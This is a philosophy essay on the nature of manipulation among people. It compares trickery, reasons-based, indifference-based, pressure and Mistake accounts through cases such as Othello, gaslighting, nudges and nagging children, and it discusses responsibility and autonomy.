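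David's trick didn't interfere with the workings of Jack's judgement. David needed to understand Jack's judgement well enough to predict it, and he then relied on it to work as usual. The trick is therefore a counterexample to the claim that manipulation always interferes with judgement, which would imply that manipulated people always lose some rational control.

Vladimir Krstić, who had argued jointly with Chantelle Saville that all deception is manipulation, published a critique of Cohen's distinction in 2024. Gaslighting is one reason to doubt that the distinction is sharp. If Irving convinces Tonya that her memory is unreliable, he changes the content of her beliefs by giving her a false one. But she then stops checking what he tells her against what she remembers, so her judgement also works less well.

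One of Gorin's cases also seems to fall on both sides. A researcher truthfully tells terminally ill patients that a new drug has worse side effects than their present one but extends life twice as long. He does not mention that this means two months instead of one. The patients' evidence lacks a figure they need. They are also desperate, and the researcher counts on them to seize on the one hopeful thing they have heard without asking for the figure.

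So whether a deceived person loses rational control depends largely on what the false belief is about. Tonya's belief about her memory weakens her capacities. Jack's belief about Susan doesn't affect his capacities, and like the tourist with the out-of-date map, he has lost only an accurate picture of his situation.

An example from Carol Rovane, which Gorin also uses, shows how this loss can amount to control by another person. You always take your umbrella when your housemates take theirs, and you check whether they have by looking at the stand by the door. I think it would be funny to make you carry yours, so I remove all the others. You see that they are gone, conclude that your housemates expect rain, and take your umbrella. Your habit is sensible, and because you follow it so reliably, I can decide on any morning whether you will carry an umbrella. If a thief had stolen the other umbrellas,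 you would have made the same mistake without anyone controlling you.

### Exploiting the capacity to respond to reasons

The umbrella trick works only on someone who draws conclusions from what is in the stand. This reliance on the target's reasoning is central to Massimo Renzo's account. In his 2025 article *Why Manipulation Is Wrong*, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that manipulators intentionally interfere with people's "efforts to adequately respond to their reasons for action" to make them fall short. People can fall short by failing to do what they have reason to do, or by doing it for the wrong reason. He says manipulators bring this about by "exploiting our capacity to exercise our practical agency".

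The definition rests on the idea that manipulators get what they want through the target's own decision. When people decide, they try to respond to the reasons they have, so a manipulator needs a target who is able to do this and is trying to. A persuader needs such a target too but wants the attempt to succeed, whereas a manipulator wants it to go wrong.

Political deception can use the target's reasoning. In an earlier article about war, Renzo describes governments that present a war for financial or strategic advantage as necessary to neutralise a threat, because they could not win enough support if they revealed their real aims. Such a government needs citizens who care about threats and can think about them, because it uses their willingness to support a justified war to win their support for an unjustified one.

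On this account, what the psychologists did to Sweet Sally differs in kind from what Irving does to Tonya, because they gave her a killer's values overnight without using her ability to respond to reasons. The view that manipulation works by bypassing reason instead treats such complete bypassing as the extreme form of manipulation.

Renzo's account can cover paternalistic manipulation, where the manipulator acts for the target's own good, because it includes cases in which the target does the right thing for the wrong reason. Gorin describes Mildred, who has dementia and probably an infection. Her son Nathaniel cannot persuade her to go to hospital, but he knows she would go if her husband, who died years ago, asked her to. She often mistakes Nathaniel for him. The next time she does, Nathaniel plays along and tells her that he would like her to go, and she agrees. She does what she has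 reason to do, but she does it because of a wish she attributes to her dead husband, not because of the infection. The severely depressed patient in Gorin's other case similarly makes the right decision because of her doctor's wording.

It is not always clear what counts as "the wrong reason", however. A child may hold still for the dentist to earn a sticker, not for the sake of his teeth, but few people would call the sticker manipulative. Renzo could say that the sticker gives the child a further reason, and that acting on that reason is no failure. A real request from Mildred's husband would also have given her a further reason. Her reason seems to be the wrong one only because it rests on a false belief, so Renzo's account and a trickery account explain this case in much the same way.

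Noggle's main worry is that it isn't clear which of the many notions of a reason Renzo means. Reasons may be objective or depend on what a person believes, and they may be moral or concern only the person's own interests. For example, Ms Jackson was ninety when her doctor put her off a scarce treatment by quoting the death rate instead of the survival rate. Her own interests favoured the treatment, but morality may have favoured leaving it for a younger patient. On Renzo's account this conflict need not matter, because the wording changed her mind, and wording is not a reason of any kind.

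That reply doesn't work for Jacques. His cousin James, who wanted to inherit his money, argued him out of his belief in God, and so out of his reason for living. If reasons depend on what a person believes, Jacques responded to his perfectly and James did not manipulate him. If reasons are objective, Jacques may have made a terrible mistake, which James set out to cause. We can't apply the account to this case until we know which notion of reasons it uses.

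Renzo's account rules out loss of choice, whichever notion he chooses. As he describes it, successful manipulation requires some loss of rational control, because the target's attempt to respond to reasons goes wrong. The target's capacity to respond to reasons may be unimpaired, as it is in the citizens who support the war. Manipulation is also a form of control by another, since the manipulator uses the target's agency.

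Renzo's account will not cover every case that philosophers have called manipulation. Cohen describes Nicole, whose neighbour Isaac has felt worthless since a stroke left him with a minor disability. Isaac used to take pride in his carpentry and he is fond of Nicole, so instead of buying a shelf she asks him to make one. Cohen thinks she manipulates him, though kindly and without deceiving him. But Nicole does need a shelf, and helping a neighbour is a good reason for Isaac to build one. If he has not fallen short in any way, Renzo has to deny that she has manipulated him, which many people will be happy to do.

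### Manipulators who do not care about reasons

Manipulation can also be defined without requiring any fault in the target, real or intended. Gorin starts with an honest persuader who discovers halfway through a conversation that his argument is unsound. He will usually stop, even if his listener hasn't noticed and agrees with him, because he wants her to be convinced for the right reasons. A manipulator would have no reason to stop. Gorin therefore proposes that manipulation is influence that "deliberately fails to track reasons".

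An influence can fail to track reasons in more than one way. Often the manipulator thinks the target has no good reason to do what he wants, as when David drives Jack away from Susan. Gorin calls this unreasonable manipulation. In other cases the target has a good reason, but it isn't what motivates the manipulator. One example is the man who spends two months giving you sound advice so that you will later believe his lie. He would stop if he learned that you were gullible enough to believe him anyway, or too suspicious ever to do so. A paternalistic manipulator such as Nathaniel does care whether the target has good reason to act, but he chooses his method only because it works. When manipulated people do end up acting on good reasons, Gorin attributes this to "normative luck".

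Klenk objects that it would be too demanding to require influencers to care whether the outcome is reasonable for the target. A marketer who puts up a poster listing the real benefits of a new medicine need not care about the lives of everyone who walks past. For Klenk, it matters whether she cares how she influences them. He holds that manipulators are careless about whether their method reveals reasons. A method reveals reasons if it makes people more likely to act on the reasons they have because they recognise them. Both arguments and displays of emotion can do this.

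Klenk states two conditions and holds that someone manipulates if they violate either:

1. If the method had not revealed reasons to the target, the influencer would have chosen a different one.
2. If the influencer had chosen a method, it would have revealed reasons to the target.

Klenk adds the second condition because of an imaginary case in which you can influence the perfectly logical Mr Spock only by sending him written proofs. Proofs always reveal reasons to Spock, so you could never violate the first condition, yet Klenk thinks you might still manipulate him. The second condition does not seem to help, because if proofs are your only method, you will always satisfy it too.

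People who are careful but unlucky also violate the conditions. Suppose a teacher draws a diagram that she sincerely thinks will clarify a point, and it confuses the class instead. Her method revealed no reasons and she chose it anyway, so she violates both conditions, but she isn't careless. Klenk's informal description, that people avoid manipulation by trying to pick a method that reveals reasons, works better because the teacher did try to pick one.

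Klenk compares manipulation to bullshit because the bullshitter is similarly careless about truth. The comparison suits people who sulk or turn on the charm without scheming. Marcia Baron also allows that manipulators can be reckless. They intend to get someone to do something, but need not intend to do it manipulatively. In an earlier paper, she treated manipulativeness as a vice of excess in how, when and how much one tries to influence others. The opposite vice is doing too little to influence them, as when a host fails to stop a drunken guest from driving home. Noggle doubts that excess alone can identify manipulation, because coercion is excessive too. So is continuing to offer sound arguments to someone who has the right to decide for herself and has asked you to stop.

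Kate Manne goes further than Baron. She describes Joan, who gives extravagant gifts to relatives who have neglected her. The gifts make them feel guilty, and Manne thinks Joan is manipulating them even though she does not consciously intend to make them feel that way. Manne adds that people can behave manipulatively while consciously intending not to. Cohen replies that Joan still intends to influence her relatives, whatever she tells herself. That seems a fair description of the case, but it is consistent with Manne's main point that people need not recognise their own behaviour as manipulative.

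If Joan's relatives have neglected her, their guilt may be appropriate. They would then have no false belief or unsuitable emotion, and they would be doing what they should by visiting her more often. Joan does not manipulate them on a trickery account with an objective standard, but she does on Klenk's account if her need for attention leaves her indifferent to whether the gifts help them see what they owe her. So on accounts based on the manipulator's attitude, people can be manipulated without any loss of rational control.

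Klenk's account may count too much as manipulation. He accepts that lovers often manipulate each other and that parents often manipulate young children, but replies that manipulation is not always wrong. His poster example raises a harder problem. Suppose two marketers put up identical posters listing a medicine's real benefits. The first would never have considered using anything but accurate information, while the second would have used a cartoon tiger if it had sold more pills. On Klenk's account, only the second marketer manipulates people, although passers-by learn the same facts from both posters. Klenk could answer that a bullshitter may also happen to say something true. That is a good defence of calling the second marketer manipulative, but a less convincing reason to tell someone who read the poster that she has been manipulated.

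The reader has made her own choice, reasoned as well as she would have in front of the other poster, and could have walked past either. If she has lost control, it would have to be because someone else controls her, and that control would have to consist in what would have happened if the medicine had been useless. The first marketer would have had nothing to put on a poster, but the second would still have used the tiger, and if the tiger had worked, she would have bought the pills anyway. Whether she buys them therefore depends on the medicine's merits in the first case and on whether the company wants her to in the second.

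This is one way to explain the difference between relying on people's judgement and using it. Those who rely on it accept an unfavourable decision, while those who use it will try something else. But the second marketer is in much the same position as Black, who was ready to tamper with Jones's brain but never had to. Unlike Black, the marketer gave information to the reader, but his willingness to use the tiger played no part in her decision.

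## Pressure, weakness of will and how hard an influence is to resist

When a father gives in to a child who nags him for ice cream, he usually does so because refusing has become unpleasant. Some philosophers treat this kind of pressure as a form of manipulation and describe it as a way of controlling people.

The most influential treatment comes from medical ethics. In *A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (1986), Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King place influences on a scale from fully controlling to not controlling at all. On their account, coercion is always controlling and rational persuasion never is, because the listener willingly accepts the reasons. Manipulation covers a wide range in between, from highly controlling to hardly controlling at all.

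On their theory, people act autonomously if they act intentionally, understand what they are doing and are free from controlling influences. Understanding and freedom from control come in degrees, and people seldom have either completely, so the theory requires only a substantial amount of each. A patient may therefore act autonomously even when she is manipulated, if the manipulation controls her only slightly.

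The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry quotes one of their cases, in which a patient is not convinced that she should take a drug, but her doctor makes clear that he will be upset if she doesn't. She is intimidated, and agrees because she thinks this will improve their relationship. Refusing would be "awkward and difficult", whereas it would be overwhelmingly difficult if he had coerced her.

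This patient's decision may be sensible. If she will need this doctor for years, she has a reason to stay on good terms with him. But his displeasure may instead frighten her into exaggerating how much it matters, in which case she has lost some rational control. Faden, Beauchamp and King do not have to decide between these explanations, because their scale measures how hard the doctor is to resist, not how well she reasons.

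### Manipulation on a scale of force

The legal philosopher Joel Feinberg proposed a similar scale, which runs from compulsion through coercion, coercive pressure, manipulation, persuasion and enticement to simple requests. He places the line between forcing people to act and merely getting them to act somewhere within the range of manipulation and persuasion. Depending on where the line falls, some or all manipulation forces people to act, and some persuasion might too, though Faden, Beauchamp and King would deny that persuasion ever does.

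Michael Kligman and Charles Culver (1992) add a condition about the influencer's aim. They think an influence becomes manipulative when the influencer stops trying mainly to convince someone in good faith and instead tries mainly to "procure or engineer the needed assent" by calculated pressure on whatever seems manipulable in that person's motives. Coercion, they think, uses incentives so strong that it would be unreasonable to expect any rational person to resist. This implies that we could reasonably expect at least some rational people to resist manipulative pressure, but not that those who give in are irrational.

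Most of these philosophers hold only that some manipulation consists of pressure. But non-coercive pressure is not always manipulative. A shop that closes at five pressures its customers to hurry without manipulating them. A scale that measures only the amount of pressure cannot exclude this case, but Kligman and Culver can, because the shop is not trying to engineer anyone's assent.

Cohen doubts that manipulation and coercion occupy different parts of a single scale. The warning "If you do X, you risk being arrested" expresses the coercive force of the state. But a teenager may feel much more pressure when the girl he has a crush on tells him that doing X would make him really cool, and that might be a manipulative trick. Cohen also points out that some philosophers think manipulation becomes coercion when the pressure becomes irresistible, while others think it does when responsibility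 shifts to the influencer. These two points need not coincide. A brave bank clerk might be able to defy an armed robber, but if she hands over the money, the robber is still to blame.

Cohen's examples count against defining manipulation by how hard it is to resist. They do not show that resistibility is unimportant, because someone who can hardly refuse has lost something even if the influence is not manipulation.

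### Nudges and prods

The debate about nudges has produced the most detailed account of resistibility. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who introduced the term, wrote that a nudge must be "easy and cheap to avoid", but admitted that they had no clear definition of "easily avoided". Saghai (2013) tries to provide one in *Salvaging the concept of nudge*. He argues that an influence preserves someone's freedom of choice only if it keeps all her options open and is also "substantially noncontrolling", which means that she could easily avoid doing what the influencer wants if she did not want to do it.

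For Saghai, a nudge meets both conditions and works mainly by triggering "shallow cognitive processes". These are quick, undemanding ways of responding that involve either no deliberation or only an incomplete form of it. If an influence works in the same way and leaves the options open, but is substantially controlling, he calls it a "behavioural prod". An influence is resistible if the target is able to oppose the pressure, and easily resistible if she can do so without effort. Her ability to resist easily depends on three things:

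1. She has the capacity to become aware of the pressure.
2. She has the capacity to inhibit the response that the influence triggers.
3. Neither the influence nor her circumstances significantly undermine the relatively effortless use of these capacities.

In practice the last condition excludes the most cases. Saghai lists time pressure, stress, fatigue, anxiety, distraction, mental load and submission to perceived authority among the things that undermine people's ability to resist. At least one of these affects the intimidated patient, so she probably could not easily resist her doctor.

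By this test, a cafeteria that puts healthy food at eye level is nudging its customers, and so is a health programme that supplies generic drugs unless patients ask for the brand name. But Saghai thinks viewers cannot easily resist a drug advertisement in which a monotonous voice reads out the side effects over pictures of butterflies and happy people. His clearest example of a prod is an experiment in which researchers falsely suggested to participants that they had loved asparagus the first time they tried it as children. The participants later reported liking asparagus more and would pay more for it.

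Deception is an awkward case for the test. In *The concept of nudge and its moral significance* (2013), a reply to critics, Saghai accepts Gerald Dworkin's point that a lie does not weaken anyone's capacity to resist, but he thinks a lie can prevent people from using that capacity. The asparagus researchers said they were studying how food preferences relate to personality, so participants had no reason to be on their guard. Similarly, Jack could easily have questioned David's misleading hint about Susan's religion, but he had no reason to think he should.

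### Resisting without noticing

De Marco and Douglas (2023), in *Nudge Transparency Is Not Required for Nudge Resistibility*, reject Saghai's first condition, which requires that people be able to notice the pressure. They imagine Giovanni, a chief executive who wants his employees to buy the expensive, unhealthy snacks in the company cafeteria. He has the staff put these at eye level and tells nobody in the office. Jacob has avoided unhealthy food for years because he wants an athletic body. He sees the snacks, looks for something healthier and takes that. He doesn't know that the position of food can affect what people choose, or that anyone arranged it for this purpose, yet he resists easily.

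Jacob's goal, rather than any knowledge of Giovanni's plan, protects him. Saghai's reply to his critics already partly accounts for such cases, because he allows that people can unconsciously detect a conflict with their goals and often control themselves through habit.

Saghai's test tells us little about people with no firm preference. If someone doesn't mind whether she does something, it makes no sense to ask whether she could easily refuse if she did not want to do it. Saghai originally concluded that influences which create a preference from nothing are not nudges, although they may not be substantially controlling either. In his reply he says only that they may or may not be easily resistible. Gabby is such a case. Daphne led her step by step from one option to another, and Gabby did not mind where she ended up. She had no contrary wish for Daphne's influence to overcome, so how hard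 it would have been to refuse tells us very little about what Daphne did to her.

### Effort, cost and the likelihood of refusal

"Hard to resist" can mean at least three things: that refusing takes effort, that refusing means giving up something valuable, or that few people refuse. Someone who has just quit smoking may need a great effort to turn down a cigarette, although she loses nothing by refusing and benefits from it. Someone offered a million dollars for a pair of shoes gives up a lot of money by refusing, but might refuse without effort. Ticking a box to opt out of a default takes no effort and requires giving up nothing, yet many people never tick it.

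The likelihood of refusal is the least reliable of these measures of control. Nearly everyone who is truthfully told that the building is on fire will leave, but the warning does not deprive them of control. Saghai therefore asks whether people could refuse if they wanted to, not how many do. His test has its own difficulty, because some manipulators change what people want. When Irving charms Tonya into wanting to please him, she could easily say no if she did not want to please him. Beth, whose dean had brainwashers give her a colleague's values, could easily go home at five if she wanted to.

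In his reply to critics, Saghai improves the wording by asking whether the target can easily resist the influencer's attempt, not just whether she could easily avoid the act. Beth had no chance to resist the brainwashers, so they controlled her. It is much harder to say whether Tonya could have resisted Irving's charm, because people seldom notice that they are starting to like someone in time to decide against it.

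We also need to know whose ability to resist matters. Faden, Beauchamp and King accept that this ability varies with each person's psychological vulnerabilities, but for public policy they recommend asking how an average person would react. Brynn Welch, in *Shifting the concept of nudge* (2013), reads Saghai's definition as requiring us to ask whether the influence is easily resistible from the target's own perspective. An average is useful to officials who have to choose one policy for millions of people, but it cannot show whether a particular patient lost control. A patient who is terrified of doctors may find it hard to resist a doctor's displeasure that most people would ignore.

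An influence can be very easy to resist and still be manipulative. Cohen gives the example of someone who asks to jump the queue for a photocopier "because I have to make some copies", which is equally true of everyone else in the queue. In a 1978 experiment by Ellen Langer and colleagues, 60% of people let a stranger with five pages go first when given no reason, compared with 93% when given this empty reason and 94% when told the stranger was in a rush. With twenty pages, the empty reason worked no better than giving none. People seem to have gone along without much thought when little was at stake, though they could easily have said no. If Cohen is right that such a request is manipulative, then manipulation can slightly reduce people's rational control while leaving them entirely able to refuse.

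Saghai distinguishes influences by how much control they take away. He does not claim that easily resistible influences are always acceptable, or that controlling ones are always wrong. Faden, Beauchamp and King seem right that manipulation can take away a lot of control or very little.

### Playing on a weakness

In his 1978 article on manipulation, Joel Rudinow begins with the idea that people attempt to manipulate someone if they try to influence that person's behaviour by deception, by pressure or by playing on a supposed weakness. He then argues that pressure is manipulative only if the manipulator directs it at a supposed weakness that will make the target unable to resist. This leaves two alternatives in the definition, deception and playing on a supposed weakness, which makes it disjunctive.

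The restriction excludes the shop that closes at five but includes Adams, who drinks in front of Wilson, a recovering alcoholic, to make him relapse. The word "supposed" matters because Rudinow is defining attempts to manipulate, and Adams would still have tried to manipulate Wilson even if he were wrong about Wilson's past. When the attempt succeeds and the manipulator is right about the weakness, the target loses a good deal of control because he cannot resist the pressure.

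It is less clear what counts as a weakness. In one of Cohen's examples, a beggar follows a family until they enter an expensive chocolate shop, then approaches the father as the man reaches for his money in front of his children. The father usually prefers to give to organisations, and a minute earlier he would not have stopped. Now he gives, because he is struck by the contrast between the chocolates and the beggar's need and wants to set an example. Cohen thinks the beggar has manipulated the father, although the father acted on his own values throughout. The beggar exploits the father's conscience, and perhaps his embarrassment. If a conscience is a weakness, "weakness" means little more than anything a manipulator can use. If it isn't, the definition covers this case only if embarrassment also moved the father.

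The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry raises the more general problem that defining manipulation as deception or pressure covers more cases but does not explain why both should count as manipulation.

### Changing the situation

The target in Rudinow's best-known case is an admitting officer at a psychiatric clinic who has no obvious weakness. Smith told her what he was going to do, so his scene on the water tower fools the police but not her. Rudinow's definition, as worded, still covers her, because Smith influences her behaviour by deceiving the police.

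Noggle classifies what Smith does to the police as psychological manipulation and what Smith does to the officer as situational manipulation. Noggle compares the first to a trick, which gets people to choose one of their options without removing any, and the second to a trap, which removes options.

Noggle also separates two kinds of situational manipulation. Opponents of a bill sometimes attach an amendment so unappealing that the bill's supporters vote against the bill. This "wrecking amendment" changes the supporters' decision by making a different vote the sensible one. Gerrymandering, the redrawing of electoral districts to favour one party, need not change anyone's decision. The political scientist William Riker called tactics like this "heresthetic", or "structuring the world so you can win". In one of his cases, the chairman of a flying club arranges the order of the votes on which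 aircraft to lease so that his preference wins.

Gerrymandering manipulates the election but not the voters. They lose power over the result, but nobody steers their decisions, so they can still vote for the same candidates for the same reasons. In contrast, someone deliberately changed the decisions of the admitting officer and the supporters of the wrecked bill. This put them under another person's control, although they lost no rational control. According to Noggle, situational manipulation limits people's ability to pursue what they have autonomously decided on, whereas psychological manipulation interferes with how they decide.

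Claudia Mills would rather not call the officer manipulated, because she reserves the word for certain changes inside the target's mind rather than in the target's circumstances. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out that this distinction is hard to draw. Irving's threat to sulk, a form of emotional blackmail, changes Tonya's circumstances, because she can no longer do Y and keep his friendship. Iago also changes Othello's surroundings when he drops a handkerchief where it will mislead him. The threat seems to tamper with Tonya's mind at least as directly as the handkerchief tampers with Othello's.

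To assess control, it is more useful to ask how the change affects the target's decision. The handkerchief misleads Othello. But if Irving means his threat, Tonya learns the real consequences of doing Y, just as the officer learns her real position when the police arrive. Tonya and the officer may therefore reason equally well and suffer the same kind of loss, even though one tactic seems more personal than the other.

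One could reply that Smith comes closer to coercing the officer than to manipulating her, since he threatens to leave her no choice and then does. But she refuses when he threatens her, and only what he does afterwards changes her mind. If Smith does manipulate her, as Rudinow and Noggle think, then manipulation does not require any loss of rational control. Anyone who wants to keep that requirement has to agree with Mills that her case is not manipulation.

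### Giving in as a mistake

Robert Noggle (2020), in *Pressure, trickery, and a unified account of manipulation*, tries to explain pressure without relying on changes to the target's circumstances. He argues that manipulative pressure works only if the target acts akratically, that is, against her own judgement of what is best. On his view, trickery leads people into a faulty belief, desire or emotion, and pressure leads them into a faulty choice. Both are mistakes, which would explain why "manipulation" covers such different tactics. Noggle (2025), in *Manipulation*, develops this into the Mistake Account, on which manipulation works by introducing a mistake into the target's mental states or processes.

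A father's daughter wants an ice cream just before dinner. He thinks it would be better to refuse if she stayed quiet, but she will nag him if he refuses. If his reasons for refusing outweigh the unpleasantness of her nagging, refusing is still his best option, and if he buys the ice cream anyway, he has chosen the lesser good. If the nagging outweighs those reasons, it has made buying the ice cream the sensible thing to do.

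The Mistake Account fits the first possibility well. After the fifteenth request, the father thinks "I really shouldn't" but hands over the money anyway. In his 2025 book, Noggle notes that people tend to prefer a lesser good when it is immediately available. Here, buying the ice cream brings quiet at once, whereas the benefits of holding out come later.

This father has lost only some of his rational control, since he knows what he is doing and chooses to do it. Philosophers usually distinguish akrasia from compulsion by saying that an akratic person could have acted on their better judgement. So if Noggle is right, manipulative pressure always leaves its victims able to refuse, but they fail to use this ability.

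Some parents who give in are not akratic in this strict sense. A tired father may persuade himself that one ice cream won't spoil dinner, and so change his judgement before he acts. The Mistake Account can still cover him if his new belief is false, but his mistake would then resemble the kind that tricksters induce.

Suppose a second father is on the phone to a hospital about his mother's test results when his daughter starts to nag. He decides that hearing the doctor matters far more than dinner, and buys the ice cream. His daughter nags in the same way as the first girl, and it works, but he makes no mistake. On the Mistake Account, she has not manipulated him into buying it.

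Noggle could say that the second father did make a mistake, because rewarding nagging teaches children to nag. That is often true, but this father may have considered it and decided to make an exception today. It would be better to say that he has simply made a trade to get quiet, as people sometimes pay a street musician to move on. Those who think his daughter manipulated him have to admit that she got him to do what she wanted without any loss of his rational control.

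Emotional blackmail raises a related problem. If Tonya only slightly prefers Y and Irving's friendship means a great deal to her, she may be right to give in to his threat, so the Mistake Account implies that he has not manipulated her. If she cares little about his friendship and gives in only to avoid an unpleasant evening, the account implies that he has manipulated her. Irving would therefore stop being a manipulator once his threat had enough influence over her. Noggle could reply that the threat then becomes coercive, which is worse than manipulation. This seems right if losing the friendship would be unbearable, but losing it may be only somewhat worse for her than giving up Y, and few people would call that coercion.

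### Sensible people who give in

Cohen's objections to the 2020 version of Noggle's theory use cases like the second father's. The best of these cases comes from Anne Barnhill. You and your partner are discussing whether to go on a family camping trip, and you don't want to go. Your partner calls out to the children, "Who wants to go on a camping trip?" They cheer. You judge, correctly, that going is now better than disappointing them, so you agree.

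Your partner has cornered you, and you understand exactly how. Cohen thinks this is clearly manipulation by pressure, and that you were wise to give in. Noggle might answer that your partner manipulated the situation and not you. But then he would have to explain why the same is not true of Irving's threat, which also works by making one option worse.

In another of Cohen's cases, you are dithering between two options, and everyone can see that you will eventually choose x, which is best by your own standards. A friend who worries that you will miss your chance badgers you until you shout, "Okay, okay, okay, I'll choose x!" Cohen says that your friend manipulated you without leading you into any mistake. This case is less convincing than the camping trip. You seem to have chosen x to stop the badgering, and choosing for that reason is arguably a mistake even though x was the right choice.

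Cohen also argues that whether a response is a mistake cannot depend only on whether it is out of proportion to the incentive. In some settings, offering sex would seem manipulative, while offering money would not, even if the two incentives were equally strong. He suggests that being somewhat easy to sway is part of living well with other people, who often see things we miss and cannot always explain them at the time. A person who sometimes yields a little more than the reasons justify may simply have good social habits.

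This last point is hard to assess without examples, since good habits can still produce mistakes in particular cases. The camping trip is a more serious problem. Unless Noggle can exclude it without also excluding most emotional blackmail, the claim that manipulative pressure always works through akrasia is too strong. The weaker claim that it often does would still explain why so many people who give in to nagging or sulking are annoyed with themselves afterwards.

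### Does willpower run out?

If pressure often works through weakness of will, it would help to know what weakens people's will. For many years, a popular answer among psychologists was ego depletion, the theory that self-control draws on a limited resource, so using it on one task leaves less for the next. In a 1998 experiment by Roy Baumeister and colleagues, hungry students sat in front of freshly baked chocolate biscuits. Those who had to eat radishes later gave up on an unsolvable puzzle after about 8 minutes, compared with about 19 minutes for those allowed to eat the chocolate.

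Michael Cholbi relied on this research in *The implications of ego depletion for the ethics and politics of manipulation* (2014). He argued that depleted people are easier to manipulate, and that manipulators can create social environments that drain people's willpower until those people's later choices are less under their control. This would explain how persistent nagging works. Each refusal would use up some of the father's self-control, until he no longer had enough to act on his judgement. *Draining the Will to Make the Sale* (2017) applies the idea to marketing, and argues that wearing down shoppers' willpower is wrong for the same reason as spiking someone's drink to impair their judgement.

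Large replications have since cast serious doubt on the effect. In 2016, 23 laboratories ran the same experiment with more than 2,100 participants and found an average effect of 0.04 standard deviations, compared with about 0.6 in an earlier review of published studies. A second project, published in 2021, involved 36 laboratories and more than 3,500 participants and found an effect of 0.06. Neither result was statistically distinguishable from zero. Using self-control for a few minutes therefore appears to weaken it very little, if at all.

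These results remove the main experimental support for thinking that every refusal leaves people with less self-control for the next. They do not show that tired people resist pressure as well as rested ones, because the experiments used short laboratory tasks, and an evening with a nagging child is longer and more irritating. Saghai's list of things that undermine resistance also includes stress, time pressure and deference to authority, which do not depend on willpower being a limited resource.

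Alternatively, the father may have as much self-control at the fifteenth request as at the first, but expect fifteen more if he refuses. The nagging has then made refusing more unpleasant without damaging his ability to decide, and whether he has lost any rational control depends on whether he correctly judges how unpleasant refusing would be.

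## Whether manipulated people stay responsible, and why manipulation is wrong

In Shakespeare's *Othello*, Iago, an officer Othello trusts, convinces him that his wife, Desdemona, is sleeping with his lieutenant, Cassio, and Othello smothers her. Hardly anyone who knows the play doubts that Iago manipulates Othello, yet most people still blame Othello for the killing. If manipulation took away control, and people were responsible only for what they control, Othello would be as innocent as someone whose arm a stranger had bumped.

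### What Othello is to blame for

Othello clearly makes a choice. He stands over Desdemona while she sleeps, thinks about what he is about to do, and refuses when she begs to live one more night. But his rational control is weaker. He demands "ocular proof" of the affair, then settles for a story about a handkerchief. When Desdemona's attendant Emilia insists under questioning that her mistress is faithful, he ignores her. Iago encourages this, for example by dropping hints and then begging Othello not to make too much of them. In *Conversational Perversions, Implicature and Sham Cancelling in Othello*, Bourne and Caddick Bourne use "conversational perversions" to mean ways of talking designed to block the mutual understanding that successful communication involves.

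Many philosophers think that the control needed for responsibility is reasons-responsiveness, the ability to recognise reasons and to act differently when the reasons differ. People can reason quite badly and still have this ability, and Othello seems to have kept it. Once Emilia reveals how Iago got the handkerchief, Othello understands what he has done. If she had told him an hour earlier, he would presumably have spared Desdemona. His jealousy may still earn him some leniency, but Murray and Lombrozo's participants were much more lenient when the manipulator bypassed the agent's reasoning, which Iago does not do.

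Othello's false belief does not excuse him either, because killing Desdemona would have been murder even if she had been unfaithful. A false belief can excuse a nurse whose colleague wants a patient dead and hands her a syringe of poison labelled as the prescribed painkiller. She checks the label and gives the injection. If she had no reason to be suspicious, she is blameless because she did not know about the poison, although she reasoned properly and could have refused. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* explains that what people must know to be responsible is not just a question of control. Deception can therefore excuse people who have lost no rational control, without always excusing those who have lost a lot.

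Pressure excuses people in a different way. Suppose Irving's sulking gets Tonya to cancel lunch with a friend. The friend may forgive her after learning how unpleasant her evening would have been if she had refused. If the same sulking gets her to lie in court, hardly anyone will forgive her. The sulking is no harder to resist in the second case, but avoiding an unpleasant evening is not a good enough reason to lie under oath.

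In *How to be morally responsible for another's free intentional action*, Blomberg argues that one person can be fully blameworthy for what another freely and intentionally does if the first intentionally creates the conditions that cause it. Others can be to blame too, so blaming Othello does not excuse Iago, and Iago's guilt need not reduce Othello's.

Iago, however, cannot legitimately blame Othello, even if Othello is blameworthy. Philosophers say that he lacks the standing to blame. *Manipulation Arguments and the Moral Standing to Blame* (2015) connects this topic with the free will debate. The manipulator's lack of standing could explain part of our reluctance to blame manipulated people. We may notice that the manipulator has no right to complain and wrongly conclude that nobody else does.

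### Does keeping your choice keep you autonomous?

Sarah Buss's 2005 article *Valuing Autonomy and Respecting Persons* contains the best-known argument that manipulated people remain autonomous. Buss first argues that manipulators usually rely on their targets to make a choice, as Iago relies on Othello. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Todd Long makes a similar argument in *Information Manipulation and Moral Responsibility* (2014), one of the few works to connect everyday manipulation with the global manipulation discussed in the free will debate.

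This part of the argument is right that manipulated people make their own choices, but that doesn't show they are autonomous. Beth, whose dean had brainwashers replace her values, also makes her own choices, and few people would call her autonomous for that reason alone. Buss and Long could answer that ordinary manipulators leave people's values and capacities largely as they were, which is often true. But then the argument depends on how much damage a tactic does, which would have to be judged case by case. Gaslighting, for example, can do a lot of damage.

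In the second part, Buss denies that an autonomous person would rationally refuse to be subjected to manipulation. She regards manipulation and deception as pervasive, often benign and sometimes valuable. Her main example is romantic love, which people often cultivate, and may have to cultivate, in ways we could fairly call manipulative. Someone falling for a new acquaintance may hide his bad temper, pretend to have other plans on Friday, and choose a restaurant for its lighting. Most people would not want a world in which suitors described themselves impartially.

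Some seduction is harder to welcome. Eric Cave's *Unsavory Seduction and Manipulation* begins with a scene from *The Game*, Neil Strauss's book about pickup artists. Ross Jeffries asks an uninterested waitress questions that bring back feelings of attraction, then "anchors" these feelings to gestures and objects so he can call them up at will. In *Sexual liberalism and seduction*, Cave argues that there is always a moral presumption against some kinds of seduction, even if they involve no force, fraud or exploitation of someone's desperate circumstances. Buss can agree with Cave about the waitress, since she claims only that manipulation is often benign. But an autonomous person can welcome romance in general without accepting every technique for producing it.

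People can also accept an influence that reduces their control. Patients sensibly accept sedation before an operation, even though they have less control while it lasts. So if an autonomous person would agree to some forms of manipulation, that is a reason to think those forms do not wrong her, but it gives little evidence about whether they impair her reasoning.

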